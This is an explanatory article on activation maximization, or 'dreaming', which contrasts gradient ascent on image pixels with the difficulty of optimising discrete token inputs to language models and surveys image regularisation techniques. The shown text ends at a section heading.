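# Why gradient-based dreaming works on image models but not directly on language models

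## What dreaming is and how images and text enter a network

Dreaming is a way of studying a trained neural network by building an input that activates one chosen part of it as strongly as possible. Researchers then examine the input to learn what that part responds to. The method is also called feature visualization or activation maximization. Researchers have used it since 2009 on image models, chiefly classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "bell pepper" or "school bus". For years it had little success on language models, which take in text and predict how it continues. The usual explanation is that text, unlike an image, cannot be changed gradually.

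A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and the last layer's numbers are the output. A neuron is one of the units that produce the numbers in between, and the number it produces is its activation. The results depend on the network's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable constants. In training, engineers hold the data fixed and change the weights little by little until the outputs are right. Dreaming instead changes the input while the weights stay fixed. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the blog post behind the DeepDream pictures, describes starting with an image of random noise and adjusting it gradually until the network classifies it as a banana. Its captions call the images grown from pure noise neural net "dreams".

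### The objective and the update

In mathematical form, the task is to find

x* = argmax f(x),

the input x at which f is largest. The function f is the target, the quantity inside the network that the researcher wants to drive up. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed the problem this way for the neurons of small networks, with the added condition that the input keep a fixed overall size. Some such limit is necessary. The total input to a first-layer neuron is a linear function of the pixels, so anyone could raise it forever just by scaling the image up.

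For a deep network f may have many separate peaks, and no practical method can be sure of reaching the highest. Gradient ascent climbs towards a nearby one. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one entry for each number in the input, and each entry is the rate at which the target rises when that number rises and the others stay put. One update is

x ← x + η∇f(x),

where η, the step size, is a small constant that the researcher picks by trial. Each round starts with a forward run of the network to get f(x). Then comes a backward sweep through the layers (backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses), which yields the whole gradient at once. The researcher adds a small multiple of the gradient to the input and repeats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, start from a random image and stop when the activation passes a threshold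 or the steps run out. The recipe has aged well: Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, state the same update and run 1,000 steps of a refined version of it. They apply it to convolutional networks, the older kind of image classifier, and also to a vision transformer, which shares its basic architecture with language models.

Almost anything the network computes can serve as the target. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert list a single neuron at one place in the image, a channel (the same neuron at every place) and a logit (the raw score for one output, before conversion to a probability). Logits gave them better results than probabilities. They tentatively suggest this is because the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes. The target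 can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.

Directions matter because single neurons often make poor targets. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, to cat legs and to the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find cleaner units. It takes a vector a of the model's activations, computes a much longer vector

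z = φ(W_enc a + b_enc),

and rebuilds the original from it as W_dec z + b_dec. Here φ is a simple nonlinear function, and the W's and b's are the autoencoder's own weights. A penalty during training keeps most entries of z at zero for any given input. Each entry belongs to one learned direction, an SAE latent, and to dream on latent i one sets f(x) = zᵢ. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, do this for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with autoencoders that re-express 2,304 activations through about 16,000 latents. Ideally each latent corresponds to one concept, as Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, put it, and that would make it a more precise target than a neuron.

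### Pixels, tokens and embeddings

An image enters a classifier as a grid of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. CaffeNet, the classifier Nguyen and colleagues use for most of their examples, takes 227 by 227 pixels in three channels, or 154,587 numbers. An ordinary image file stores each number as one of 256 levels, but the network can also process values between those levels, such as 131.4, and values outside the file's range. Erhan and colleagues got worse results when they forced the pixels of their dreamed handwritten digits to stay between 0 and 1, so they left the values unconstrained. Gradient ascent can therefore move every number by a tiny amount in either direction. Saving the finished picture changes each number by at most half a level, provided the number lies within the file's range.

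Strictly speaking, then, a stored image is discrete too. But its levels come in order and lie close together, and tokens have neither property.

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its index in that vocabulary. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabularies from 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 to 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 262,000. Many compact models for English still use 32,000 to 50,000, according to *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026). The index is only a label, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 need not have anything in common, and no token exists between them.

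The model first replaces each index with an embedding, a vector of real numbers that it looks up in a table. The table is a matrix with one row per token. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) lists 256,128 rows and 2,304 columns for Gemma 2 2B. The resulting 590,118,912 entries match the count of embedding parameters in the developers' report, *Gemma 2* (2024), and make up more than a fifth of the model's parameters.

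Looking up a row has no derivative, but Cardoso and colleagues describe an equivalent operation that does. Token i is represented by a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix returns row i. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0) returns (0, 2), as the lookup would. But the multiplication also works for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and returns (0.5, 1), the point halfway between the first two tokens' embeddings. The rest of the network will process that point like any other embedding, although no text produces it.

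A language model is differentiable in its embeddings, much as an image model is differentiable in its pixels. A prompt of twelve tokens enters Gemma 2 2B as 27,648 real numbers, far fewer than CaffeNet's pixels, and a researcher can run gradient ascent on them. But at most 256,128 points in the 2,304-dimensional embedding space are embeddings of tokens, and an input that has moved away from those points doesn't correspond to any text. Trying every possible text isn't feasible either. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) puts the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at about 50,000 tokens, and even that smaller vocabulary allows about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ sequences of twelve tokens.

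### Fluency

Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, and a search that cares only about the target has no reason to avoid them. Researchers therefore keep track of fluency, which is how probable a text is under a language model. The model gives each token tᵢ a probability p in light of the tokens before it. The mean cross-entropy per token is

H = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

with n the number of tokens scored, and perplexity is its exponential, e^H. Lower values mean more fluent text. A model that spread its guesses evenly over 50,000 tokens would score an H of 10.8.

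Real text does much better than that, but short excerpts score worse than one might expect because they give the model little context. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) measured twelve-token slices of the Pile, a large text corpus, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 (a perplexity of about 40) with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat anything with a cross-entropy below 6 as text that could plausibly occur. Among their own dreamed prompts, "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." has a perplexity of 25, and a string that begins "canine reading Bh triv" has one of 18,840.

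Cross-entropy is an apparently decent proxy for readability. Graham and colleagues had people rate a subset of their texts and found a correlation of 0.94 between the ratings and negative cross-entropy. Very low values often come from one repeated word, so the benchmark accepts only texts between 3 and 9. The top of that range is a perplexity of about 8,100, some twenty times the limit that Thompson and colleagues use. Although the two groups score different models and different lengths of text, the standard for "fluent" clearly varies, and results from different papers are hard to compare without the cross-entropy or perplexity values.

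### Dataset examples

A simpler way to find out what activates a neuron is to run the network over a large corpus and keep the inputs with the highest activations. These dataset examples are the standard tool for language models. Their main weakness is ambiguity. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Cardoso and colleagues see the same problem in text when a topic and a language tend to occur together. In a dreamed image, by contrast, the optimisation adds features because they raise the target, so the link between those features and the target is causal.

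A corpus also contains only what people happened to write. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia 12B, an open language model, that responds to "i.e." and to "for example". Dreaming found "i.e. for example", a combination few writers would produce, which activates the neuron more than either phrase alone. It also found that the misspelling "exmaple" activates the neuron, but so common a typo must occur in any very large corpus, so in this case dreaming only saved the labour of scanning for it.

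Dreaming takes much less compute than scanning a corpus for a handful of targets, but not for a survey of a whole model. Scanning takes about the same compute for one neuron as for thousands, since a single pass can record them all, while dreaming needs a new run for each target. One run of Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, the search algorithm that Thompson and colleagues devised, took about 200 seconds on a single graphics card. The dataset examples they used for comparison came from 500 million tokens.

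The main strength of dataset examples is their variety. *Feature Visualization*, which itself uses optimisation, acknowledges that the method generally yields one extreme example, whereas a corpus has inputs that excite a neuron strongly, moderately and barely. Above an activation of 5, for example, the Pythia neuron responds almost only to phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts bring it up to 5, and a researcher who saw only the extremes would miss them. Looking only at the top few dataset examples loses this advantage, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the usual top nine may all show the same facet. Dataset examples also show how a neuron behaves on inputs the model receives in practice, which is why Olah and colleagues use them alongside dreaming. Finally, they do not depend on a search succeeding. When dreaming on text returns a weak result, a researcher cannot tell from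 the result alone whether the target is hard to excite or the search missed the right prompt.

### The claim in three parts

Thompson and colleagues say that nobody had successfully applied dreaming to language models because the input space is discrete. Graham and colleagues give the same reason for the difficulty, and Cardoso and colleagues write that discrete text rules out direct gradient-based updates. This explanation combines three claims that each need their own evidence.

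1. In pixel space, small gradient steps add up to a large rise in the target. Calculus guarantees a rise only for a small enough step from the current point. Whether hundreds of steps in a row keep paying off is an empirical matter, which dreaming runs on image models can settle. They can also show whether the final image is recognisable, and a high activation does not guarantee that.

2. In embedding space, such steps do not lead to valid text. The telling experiments let the input drift freely, convert it back into real tokens and measure how much of the activation survives. A large loss supports the statement. It does not prove that discreteness is the cause, since language models differ from image classifiers in their training and often in their architecture as well. To isolate the cause, one needs cases that separate the two factors, such as a language model with a continuous input or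 an image model with a discrete one.

3. Token inputs therefore need another kind of algorithm, one that evaluates only real token sequences. If such an algorithm works, that shows it is sufficient. Showing that it is necessary is harder, because continuous methods would have to fail on the same targets with comparable computing time, and one clear success would refute the statement. Benchmarks can also measure how much the gradient still helps, because several of these algorithms use it to choose which tokens to try. If it helps a great deal, then what fails on text is moving the input along the gradient, and the gradient itself remains useful.

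## The mathematical argument: what a gradient can promise in each input space

A gradient describes a function only in the immediate neighbourhood of one point. Taylor's theorem limits how far the description can be off as one moves away. For an input x and a change δ,

f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + R, with |R| ≤ (L/2)‖δ‖².

The product ∇f(x)·δ multiplies each entry of the gradient by the change in the corresponding number and adds up the results, which gives the predicted change in the target. R is the error of that prediction, and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The constant L limits how quickly the gradient can change, so the gradients at two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most Ld. The inequality is a standard lemma in textbooks such as *Convex Optimization* (2014). It doesn't require the function to have a single peak,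 so it can apply to neural networks.

### Small steps in pixel space

The predicted change shrinks in proportion to the step, while the limit on the error shrinks with the square of the step. Halving δ halves the one and quarters the other. For gradient ascent, where δ = η∇f(x), the two terms combine into

f(x + η∇f) − f(x) ≥ η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f‖².

The right-hand side is positive for any η between 0 and 2/L, provided the gradient isn't zero. It is largest at η = 1/L, where the guaranteed gain is ‖∇f‖²/(2L). After each step, the researcher computes the gradient at the new point, and the guarantee applies again from there. Repeated steps can therefore move an image far from its starting noise, changing direction as needed, even though each gradient's prediction only has to hold for one short step.

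The guarantee has gaps even here. It doesn't apply where the gradient is zero, which may be at a low local maximum. Researchers also don't know L in advance for a real network. Many image networks have no finite L because they are built from units whose slope jumps at zero, and for them the inequality holds only between the jumps. In practice, researchers watch the activation and reduce η if the activation falls. They can always take a smaller step in pixel space, which is what matters for the comparison with text.

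Saving the finished image rounds each number to the nearest of 256 levels, which changes it by at most 1/510, or about 0.002, when pixel values run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three channels has 150,528 numbers, so the combined rounding error has a length of at most √150,528/510, or about 0.76. By the same measure, an all-black image and an all-white one are 388 apart.

The effect on the target is usually smaller still. At a peak the gradient is zero, so rounding can lower the target by at most (L/2) × 0.76², or about 0.29L. Elsewhere the first-order term also matters, but rounding errors don't tend to line up with the gradient, and their positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If the errors are independent, the typical first-order change is about 388 times smaller than the change from a move of the same length along the gradient. The photographs used to train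 a classifier also generally contain rounding errors of this size. A researcher can measure the actual change by running the network on the saved file and comparing the target's value with its value before rounding.

### A swap has a fixed length

Suppose a researcher replaces token u with token v at one position in a prompt. In embedding space, the change is e_v − e_u at that position and zero everywhere else. Training has fixed both embeddings, so the researcher cannot shrink this change by choosing a smaller step size η. They can choose a token whose embedding is closer to e_u, but they cannot move a tenth of the way towards a distant one, check the gradient there and decide whether to continue. The upper bound on the error is therefore (L/2)‖e_v − e_u‖², which is fixed for a given pair of tokens.

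The gradient at the current prompt still exists, and it still yields a prediction for every swap. Dropping R from the Taylor expansion leaves the swap estimate,

f(prompt with v) − f(prompt with u) ≈ (e_v − e_u)·∇f,

where ∇f is the part of the gradient that belongs to the position in question. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, devised this estimate for a different purpose, which was to make text classifiers go wrong. They derived it from one-hot vectors. Replacing token a with token b subtracts 1 in place a of the one-hot vector and adds 1 in place b, so to first order the target changes by the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. The two formulas agree, because the embedding is the one-hot vector times the embedding matrix, and the chain rule then makes the derivative for any token v equal to e_v·∇f.

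In the toy vocabulary with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), suppose the first token is at a position in the prompt where the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The dot products e_v·∇f are 0.5, −0.4 and 1.3. Swapping in the second token should therefore lower the target by 0.9, and swapping in the third should raise it by 0.8.

One backward pass produces the gradient at every position, and multiplying these gradients by the embedding matrix scores every token at every position. With twelve positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that makes 600,000 scores, including the twelve that leave the prompt unchanged. Measuring the gains exactly would take nearly 600,000 forward passes, one for each swap.

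These 600,000 prompts are a tiny part of the roughly 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ possible sequences. About 165 billion prompts differ from the current one in exactly two places. Adding two estimates from the same gradient gives a score for any such pair of swaps, but the sum leaves out any interaction between them. For example, if a neuron responds only to "New York" and the prompt contains "Los Angeles", neither "New Angeles" nor "Los York" activates the neuron, so neither swap looks worthwhile by itself.

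Ebrahimi and colleagues deal with this by recomputing the gradient after every change and using beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts as candidates. Their main target was a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four categories. In one story, changing a single letter, from "mood" to "mooP", changed the classification from World (57% confidence) to Science and Technology (95%). With ten candidate texts and permission to alter up to a tenth of the characters, the search made the classifier give a wrong answer for more than 90% of stories, even when only errors made with 90% confidence counted. So the swap estimate can find effective changes to text. But the test was forgiving, because an alphabet is far smaller than a vocabulary, a news story offers many places to make a change, and any of three wrong categories counted as a success. Dreaming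 looks for the highest activation it can get.

### A worked example

A case with one position and one-dimensional embeddings shows how badly the estimate can fail. Let the activation of a neuron be

f(e) = exp(−(e − 1)²/(2 × 0.2²)),

a bell curve with its peak of height 1 at e = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The current token sits at 0, and the vocabulary has two other tokens, at 1 and at 2. At 0 the activation is about 0.0000037 and the slope is 25 times that, about 0.000093. L is 25, the sharpest bend of the curve.

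| Candidate token | Predicted gain | True gain | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 1 | 0.00009 | 1.00 | 12.5 |
| at 2 | 0.00019 | 0 | 50 |

The estimate for the token at 1 is too low by a factor of more than 10,000, and the useless token at 2 gets the better score. A linear estimate always gives a token twice as far uphill twice the score, whatever the curve does in between. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, which allows errors of up to 12.5 at the first token and 50 at the second, but those bounds are too loose to be useful for a quantity that never exceeds 1. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the new token lies within 0.0000075 of the old one.

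A continuous optimiser climbing the same curve reaches the peak in 20 steps if each step has a length of 0.05 and the gradient supplies only the direction. Plain gradient ascent with η = 1/L = 0.04 begins with a step of 0.0000037 and needs nearly 12,000 steps. A small gradient can slow continuous optimisation too, but normalising the step length fixes this because the direction is correct all the way up. The text optimiser has the same gradient at 0, pointing in the same correct direction, but it cannot move to 0.05 and compute the gradient again.

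The search can instead run the network on both candidates and keep the better one. This is enough when there are only two candidates. With 50,000 tokens at each of twelve positions, the search can test only a small sample, and if it draws that sample from the tokens with the highest estimates, it may never test the right token.

### Why relaxation does not remove the difficulty

One option is to let the optimiser move through the points between tokens and project onto the nearest token only at the end. This succeeds in the worked example because the search ends at 1, where there is a token. If the vocabulary lacked that token, the search would still end at 1 with an activation of 1, but this point would be halfway between the two remaining tokens. Projecting onto either would bring the activation back down to 0.0000037. The search would have found the true maximum of the relaxed problem,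 in which points between tokens are allowed, but this would not help in choosing a token.

The same inequality applies to rounding pixels and to projecting embeddings onto tokens. If the ascent ends at a peak, replacing the relaxed input with a valid one at distance d lowers the objective by at most (L/2)d². For an image, d is at most 0.76, and saving the file with more levels reduces it further. For a prompt, d depends on how far from any token the ascent ends, and the vocabulary cannot be made finer after the model has been trained.

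Restricting the optimiser to weighted mixtures of tokens stops it from moving arbitrarily far from them, but the best point can still be a mixture, depending on the target function. If the activation were a linear function of the weights, some single token would always do at least as well as any mixture, since a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the values it averages. The same holds for functions that are linear in each variable separately. *On Symmetric Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (2022) gives the theorem that, for variables between 0 and 1, such a function reaches its highest and lowest values at inputs made up entirely of 0s and 1s. A language model's activations are not linear in the weights, and the bell curve is a simple example of a nonlinear function.

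A different relaxation does have this property. It draws a token at random for each position according to that position's weights, runs the network on the resulting text, and averages the activation over all possible draws, instead of averaging the embeddings and running the network once. With the tokens at 0 and 2 equally likely, this average is 0.0000037, whereas the activation of the averaged embedding is 1, so the false peak disappears. *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation* (Xiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses a relaxation of this kind, the multilinear extension, and shows that its derivative at a valid input is the exact gain from changing one variable.

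Computing exact gains requires exact evaluations of the function. The version of their algorithm that needs less computation evaluates the function once for every possible value of every variable at each step. For twelve tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that means 600,000 runs of the network per step. The swap estimate was attractive because it avoided these runs. Gumbel-softmax, a technique that draws random mixtures lying close to single tokens, keeps the gradient quick to compute but again runs the network on mixtures.

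Rounding a relaxed solution is also safe under some conditions. *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* (2022) proves a guarantee for minimization problems in which the relaxed cost is concave in each entry separately. A concave curve over an interval is lowest at one of its ends, so each entry can be moved to 0 or 1 in turn without raising the cost. Dreaming maximizes its target, so the target would have to be convex in each entry instead, meaning that it bends upwards. Nothing in a language model's training rules out curves that bend downwards, as a bell curve does around its peak. Projection to the nearest embedding is a weaker procedure in any case, because it picks the token by distance alone, regardless of the effect on the target.

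### Gradients as proposals

The most exact statement of when the swap estimate is good enough comes from research on drawing random samples from discrete distributions, where the same difficulty arises. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) treats f as the natural logarithm of a probability, up to a constant, so an input whose f is higher by 1 is e times as likely. It samples from this distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings method, which proposes a random change to the input, evaluates f at the changed input, and then accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the method visits each input in proportion to its probability. This holds for almost any way of making proposals, but poor proposals can make the method too slow to be useful.

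A good sampler proposes each neighbouring input x′, which differs from x in a single variable, with a probability proportional to exp(½(f(x′) − f(x))). It then proposes large improvements often, and the factor of ½ leaves enough chance of a return move. The rule belongs to a class that Zanella introduced in *Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces* (2017) and showed to be optimal in high dimensions under certain regularity conditions. *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) notes that this optimality holds when the proposed changes are sufficiently local. But computing the probabilities requires the value of f at every neighbour.

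Grathwohl and colleagues put the first-order estimate in place of the exact difference. For one-hot variables their formula is the same as the one in *HotFlip*. Each step then takes two gradient computations, one at the current input and one at the proposed input, however many neighbours there are. They prove that the cheap sampler is at least c times as efficient per step as the exact one, where

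c = exp(−½LD²)

and D is the greatest distance that a single proposal can cover. Efficiency here refers to the spectral gap, which governs how quickly the sampler forgets where it started. (The theorem has a second part, with the same c, about the accuracy of averages computed from the samples.) Their example is an Ising model, a grid of two-valued units in which each unit interacts with its four neighbours. At a weak interaction strength c is 0.67 for a grid of any size, so the cheap sampler loses at most a third of the efficiency per step and avoids an evaluation for every unit.

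A token swap changes two entries of a one-hot vector by 1 each, so D² is 2 and c is e^(−L), with L measured in one-hot coordinates. If L is 1, the gradient-based sampler keeps at least 37% of the efficiency. If L is 10, the guarantee drops to 0.005%. Because D is the fixed length of a swap, the guarantee depends only on L. The usual explanation, that dreaming fails on text because tokens are discrete, is therefore incomplete. Discreteness would do little harm if the target's gradient changed gently, because the swap estimate would then be accurate. The estimate fails when the jumps are large and the function is sharply curved.

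Dreaming needs the maximum of f, not a representative sample. Multiplying f by a large number concentrates a sampler's distribution on the best inputs, but it also multiplies L by the same number. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the setting dreaming requires.

This is only a lower limit, though, and it can be far too pessimistic. In the worked example, D is 2 and L is 25, which makes c about 2 × 10⁻²², yet the sampler would still work quite well. The exact rule proposes the token at 1 about 1.65 times as often as the token at 2, while the approximate rule proposes them about equally often. The loss is slight because the acceptance step uses the true activation.

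*A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and Liu, 2022) gives a case in which the gradient is no help. The variable θ can only be −1 or 1, and f(θ) = 2ε sin(πθ/2). The two values of f are −2ε and 2ε, which can be arbitrarily far apart. The derivative, επ cos(πθ/2), is zero at both points, so the estimated gain from moving between them is zero in either direction. For the function 2εθ, which matches f at both points, the estimate would be exact.

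The quality of the estimate therefore depends on how the function behaves between valid inputs. Zhang and colleagues advise choosing a continuous version of the function whose gradient is close to linear. They prove that in this case their sampler, which can change every variable at once using a single gradient, has a small long-run error. A researcher who dreams on a language model has much less choice, because the weights determine what the network computes for points between tokens. Ordinary training on text never tests the network at those points. The researcher still has some choice of target. A neuron that outputs exactly zero below some threshold has a zero gradient there, just like the sine function at its two points, and targeting the neuron's input instead of its output can restore a usable gradient.

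Grathwohl and colleagues also compared their method with three samplers that follow the gradient through a relaxed, continuous version of the problem and convert the results back. They tested the samplers on restricted Boltzmann machines, simple networks of two-valued units, with up to 1,000 variables. The relaxed samplers got worse as the number of variables grew and did not scale beyond about 200, while the discrete sampler performed well at every size tested. One reason they give is that a relaxed distribution can have many separate peaks and may force the sampler to take very small steps. They used the best settings from a small search for the relaxed samplers, but acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the results. Sampling two-valued units is very different from dreaming on text, but the comparison shows that the same gradient can be more useful for choosing among discrete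 moves than for guiding continuous ones.

### How far the argument reaches

All these bounds depend on L, which describes the sharpest bend anywhere in the space. One sharply curved region is enough to make L huge, even if the function is nearly straight around most of the prompts a search will visit. The failures in the worked example are therefore possible when L is large, but not necessarily common.

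The evidence from text models is mixed. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a small model on sentences of up to 20 words with a vocabulary of 10,000, which gave their sampler 200,000 possible changes at every step. The sampler accepted just over 70% of its proposals. That rate is encouraging for such a large space, but the same algorithm had supplied samples for training the model, and a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the sampler was finding the best swaps. Cardoso and colleagues, however, point out that some SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B may respond to only one token in the vocabulary, and they compare finding that token to finding a needle in a haystack. Such a latent could well resemble the narrow bell curve, and they did find the swap estimate noisy, though not useless, when they measured it.

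The mathematics doesn't settle the case of images either. If an image model had a target shaped like the example's bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in all 150,528 directions of pixel space, the worst possible rounding would remove more than 99.9% of its activation. Classifiers would hardly work if their neurons were that sensitive, but it takes experiments to establish that trained networks aren't.

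## Experiments on image models: gradient ascent on pixels and the constraints it needs

Gradient ascent on pixels produced high activations in image models almost at once. Researchers have taken much longer to get images that a person can interpret, and nearly all of their work on this has gone into constraints on the image.

### Reaching a high activation

Erhan and colleagues trained small networks, without labels, on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They started gradient ascent from random pixels, rescaled the pixel values after each step to match the average norm of the training images, and stopped when the activation had almost ceased to rise. They repeated this from nine random starts to see whether the result depended on the starting point.

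For units in the third layer, most starting points led to roughly the same pattern, and the highest activations they reached were similar. This surprised the researchers, because a unit's activation is a highly non-convex function of the input and could have many separate peaks. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or these functions come close to having a single peak. One step size worked for every unit in a layer. The researchers also fed each finished pattern to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for.

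Ascent also reaches high activations in much larger networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that dreamed images usually activate a unit far more strongly than natural images do. The gap was wide enough to use as a switch for distinguishing the two.

### Why the pictures come out as noise

Without constraints, the image that produces this high activation is usually unreadable. According to *Feature Visualization*, it is full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness alternates every pixel or two, and carefully tuning the step size doesn't remove them. A long run brings out some of what the neuron detects in photographs, but noise dominates the image. The patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes, often invisible to people, that cause a classifier to mislabel them.

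Nobody fully understands where the noise comes from. The article suggests that it may come from two common operations that shrink the image as it passes through the network. Strided convolution applies a filter only at every second position or so, and pooling summarises each small block of numbers as one. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each belong to two filter positions, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 belong to only one, so every second pixel tends to receive a larger gradient than its neighbours in the backward sweep. In two dimensions this produces a checkerboard pattern, which each step of the ascent can strengthen.

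The usual remedy is to maximise

f(x) − λR(x)

instead of f(x) alone. R measures how unlike a natural image x is, and λ sets how much that counts. Researchers who dream on text penalise low fluency for the same reason. For images, nobody has an R that captures everything natural about a photograph, so researchers have worked through a series of partial substitutes.

### Penalties on length and on differences between neighbours

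Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the method to a classifier of realistic size. It had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, the standard collection. For the score S_c of category c, they maximised

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

which charges the image I for its squared length. One update is then

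I ← (1 − 2ηλ)I + η∇S_c(I),

so each step shrinks every pixel value by the same fraction before adding the gradient. They began with an image of zeros, which for this network stood for the average photograph, and added that average back at the end. The pictures were understandable, though a single image tended to combine several aspects of a category. As in *Feature Visualization*, the score gave clearer pictures than the category's probability.

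The penalty limits contrast but doesn't favour smooth images over noisy ones, because shuffling an image's pixels leaves its length unchanged. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported that ascent from random noise didn't work very well by itself, but did work once they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels.

One way to suppress high frequencies is to penalise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Consider a row of 100 pixels, half of them black (0) and half white (1). If the two halves meet at a single edge, the total variation is 1. If black and white alternate, it is 99, although the image, treated as a vector, has the same length in both cases. Another way is to blur the image slightly after every step, which amounts to penalising higher frequencies more. Both methods also suppress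 real edges, since a sharp edge contains high frequencies too. A bilateral filter does somewhat better because it smooths the image while preserving its edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new constraints of this kind because earlier pictures had been hard to recognise.

The constrained pictures were clear enough to expose a fault in one of Google's networks. When Mordvintsev and colleagues used the method to generate dumbbells, the pictures showed them with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network's training images might not have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They also started the ascent from photographs, strengthening whatever a chosen layer already responded to. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, the ascent made it look more like one, which raised the response further, until a detailed bird appeared.

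### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

A different constraint asks that the image keep exciting the target when someone moves it a little. The objective becomes the average activation over a set of random transformations τ,

E[f(τ(x))],

and the optimiser estimates its gradient by drawing a new transformation at each step. *Feature Visualization* gives the settings behind most of its pictures. At every one of 2,560 steps, the program padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5% either way, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding off.

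Even small transformations suppress a good deal of noise, perhaps because they shift the checkerboard described above relative to the image. The checkerboard's position depends on where the network applies its filters, so when the image shifts by one pixel, the large gradients fall on different pixels of the image and partly cancel over many steps. A patch of fur 50 pixels wide overlaps itself almost completely after the same shift, so the gradients that produce it add up.

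### Changing the direction of steepest ascent

All of these methods describe the image by its pixels. *Feature Visualization* obtained better results by describing it as a sum of waves. The Fourier transform F breaks any image down into waves of brightness at different frequencies and orientations. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which says where its crests lie. The inverse transform F⁻¹ adds the waves up again. The optimiser adjusts a set of numbers z, one complex number per wave, from which the program builds the image as

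x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z).

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and w holds a fixed weight for each frequency, with smaller weights for higher frequencies. With these weights, natural images have about the same energy in every entry of z.

This looks like mere bookkeeping, because z can express any image that pixels can. But it changes where each step goes. Write T for the linear map from z to x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Tᵀ∇f, where Tᵀ is the transpose of T, so a step of size η on z changes the image by

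δ = ηTTᵀ∇f.

If F is scaled to preserve lengths, TTᵀ multiplies the part of the gradient at each frequency by w². Suppose the gradient has a size of 1 along a broad wave and 10 along a fine one, so ordinary ascent moves the image ten times as far along the fine wave. If the weights are 1 for the broad wave and 0.1 for the fine one, the new step moves the image by 1 × 1² = 1 along the broad wave and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 along the fine one, which is ten times as far along the broad wave.

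The plain gradient in pixel space and the gradient taken in z both point uphill. For a step in z, the predicted rise, ∇f·δ, equals η‖Tᵀ∇f‖², which is positive wherever the gradient isn't zero, provided no weight is zero. The two directions differ because steepest ascent means the largest gain for a given distance, and so depends on how distance is measured. Euclidean distance in pixel space gives the plain gradient. Distance in z is longer for a change in fine detail than for an equally large pixel change in coarse structure, so fine detail has to raise the target more to get the same share of the step. The peaks of f are the same under either measure, but the search may climb a different one.

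The experiments used Adam, a version of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each number separately. Adam makes the steps in z roughly equal in size, so the factor in practice is closer to w than to w², but broad waves are still favoured. The experiments also removed the correlations between colour channels, which were measured on the training images.

They report that the new images look much better and develop faster, but caution that fair comparisons are difficult because each method needs its own settings. They also couldn't tell whether the change of basis only speeds up gradient ascent or also leads it to better maxima. The image kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the optimization hadn't converged and might eventually have reached the same result as ordinary ascent. With every other constraint removed, the change of basis still seemed to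 reduce the noise.

### Fixing the magnitudes and optimising the phases

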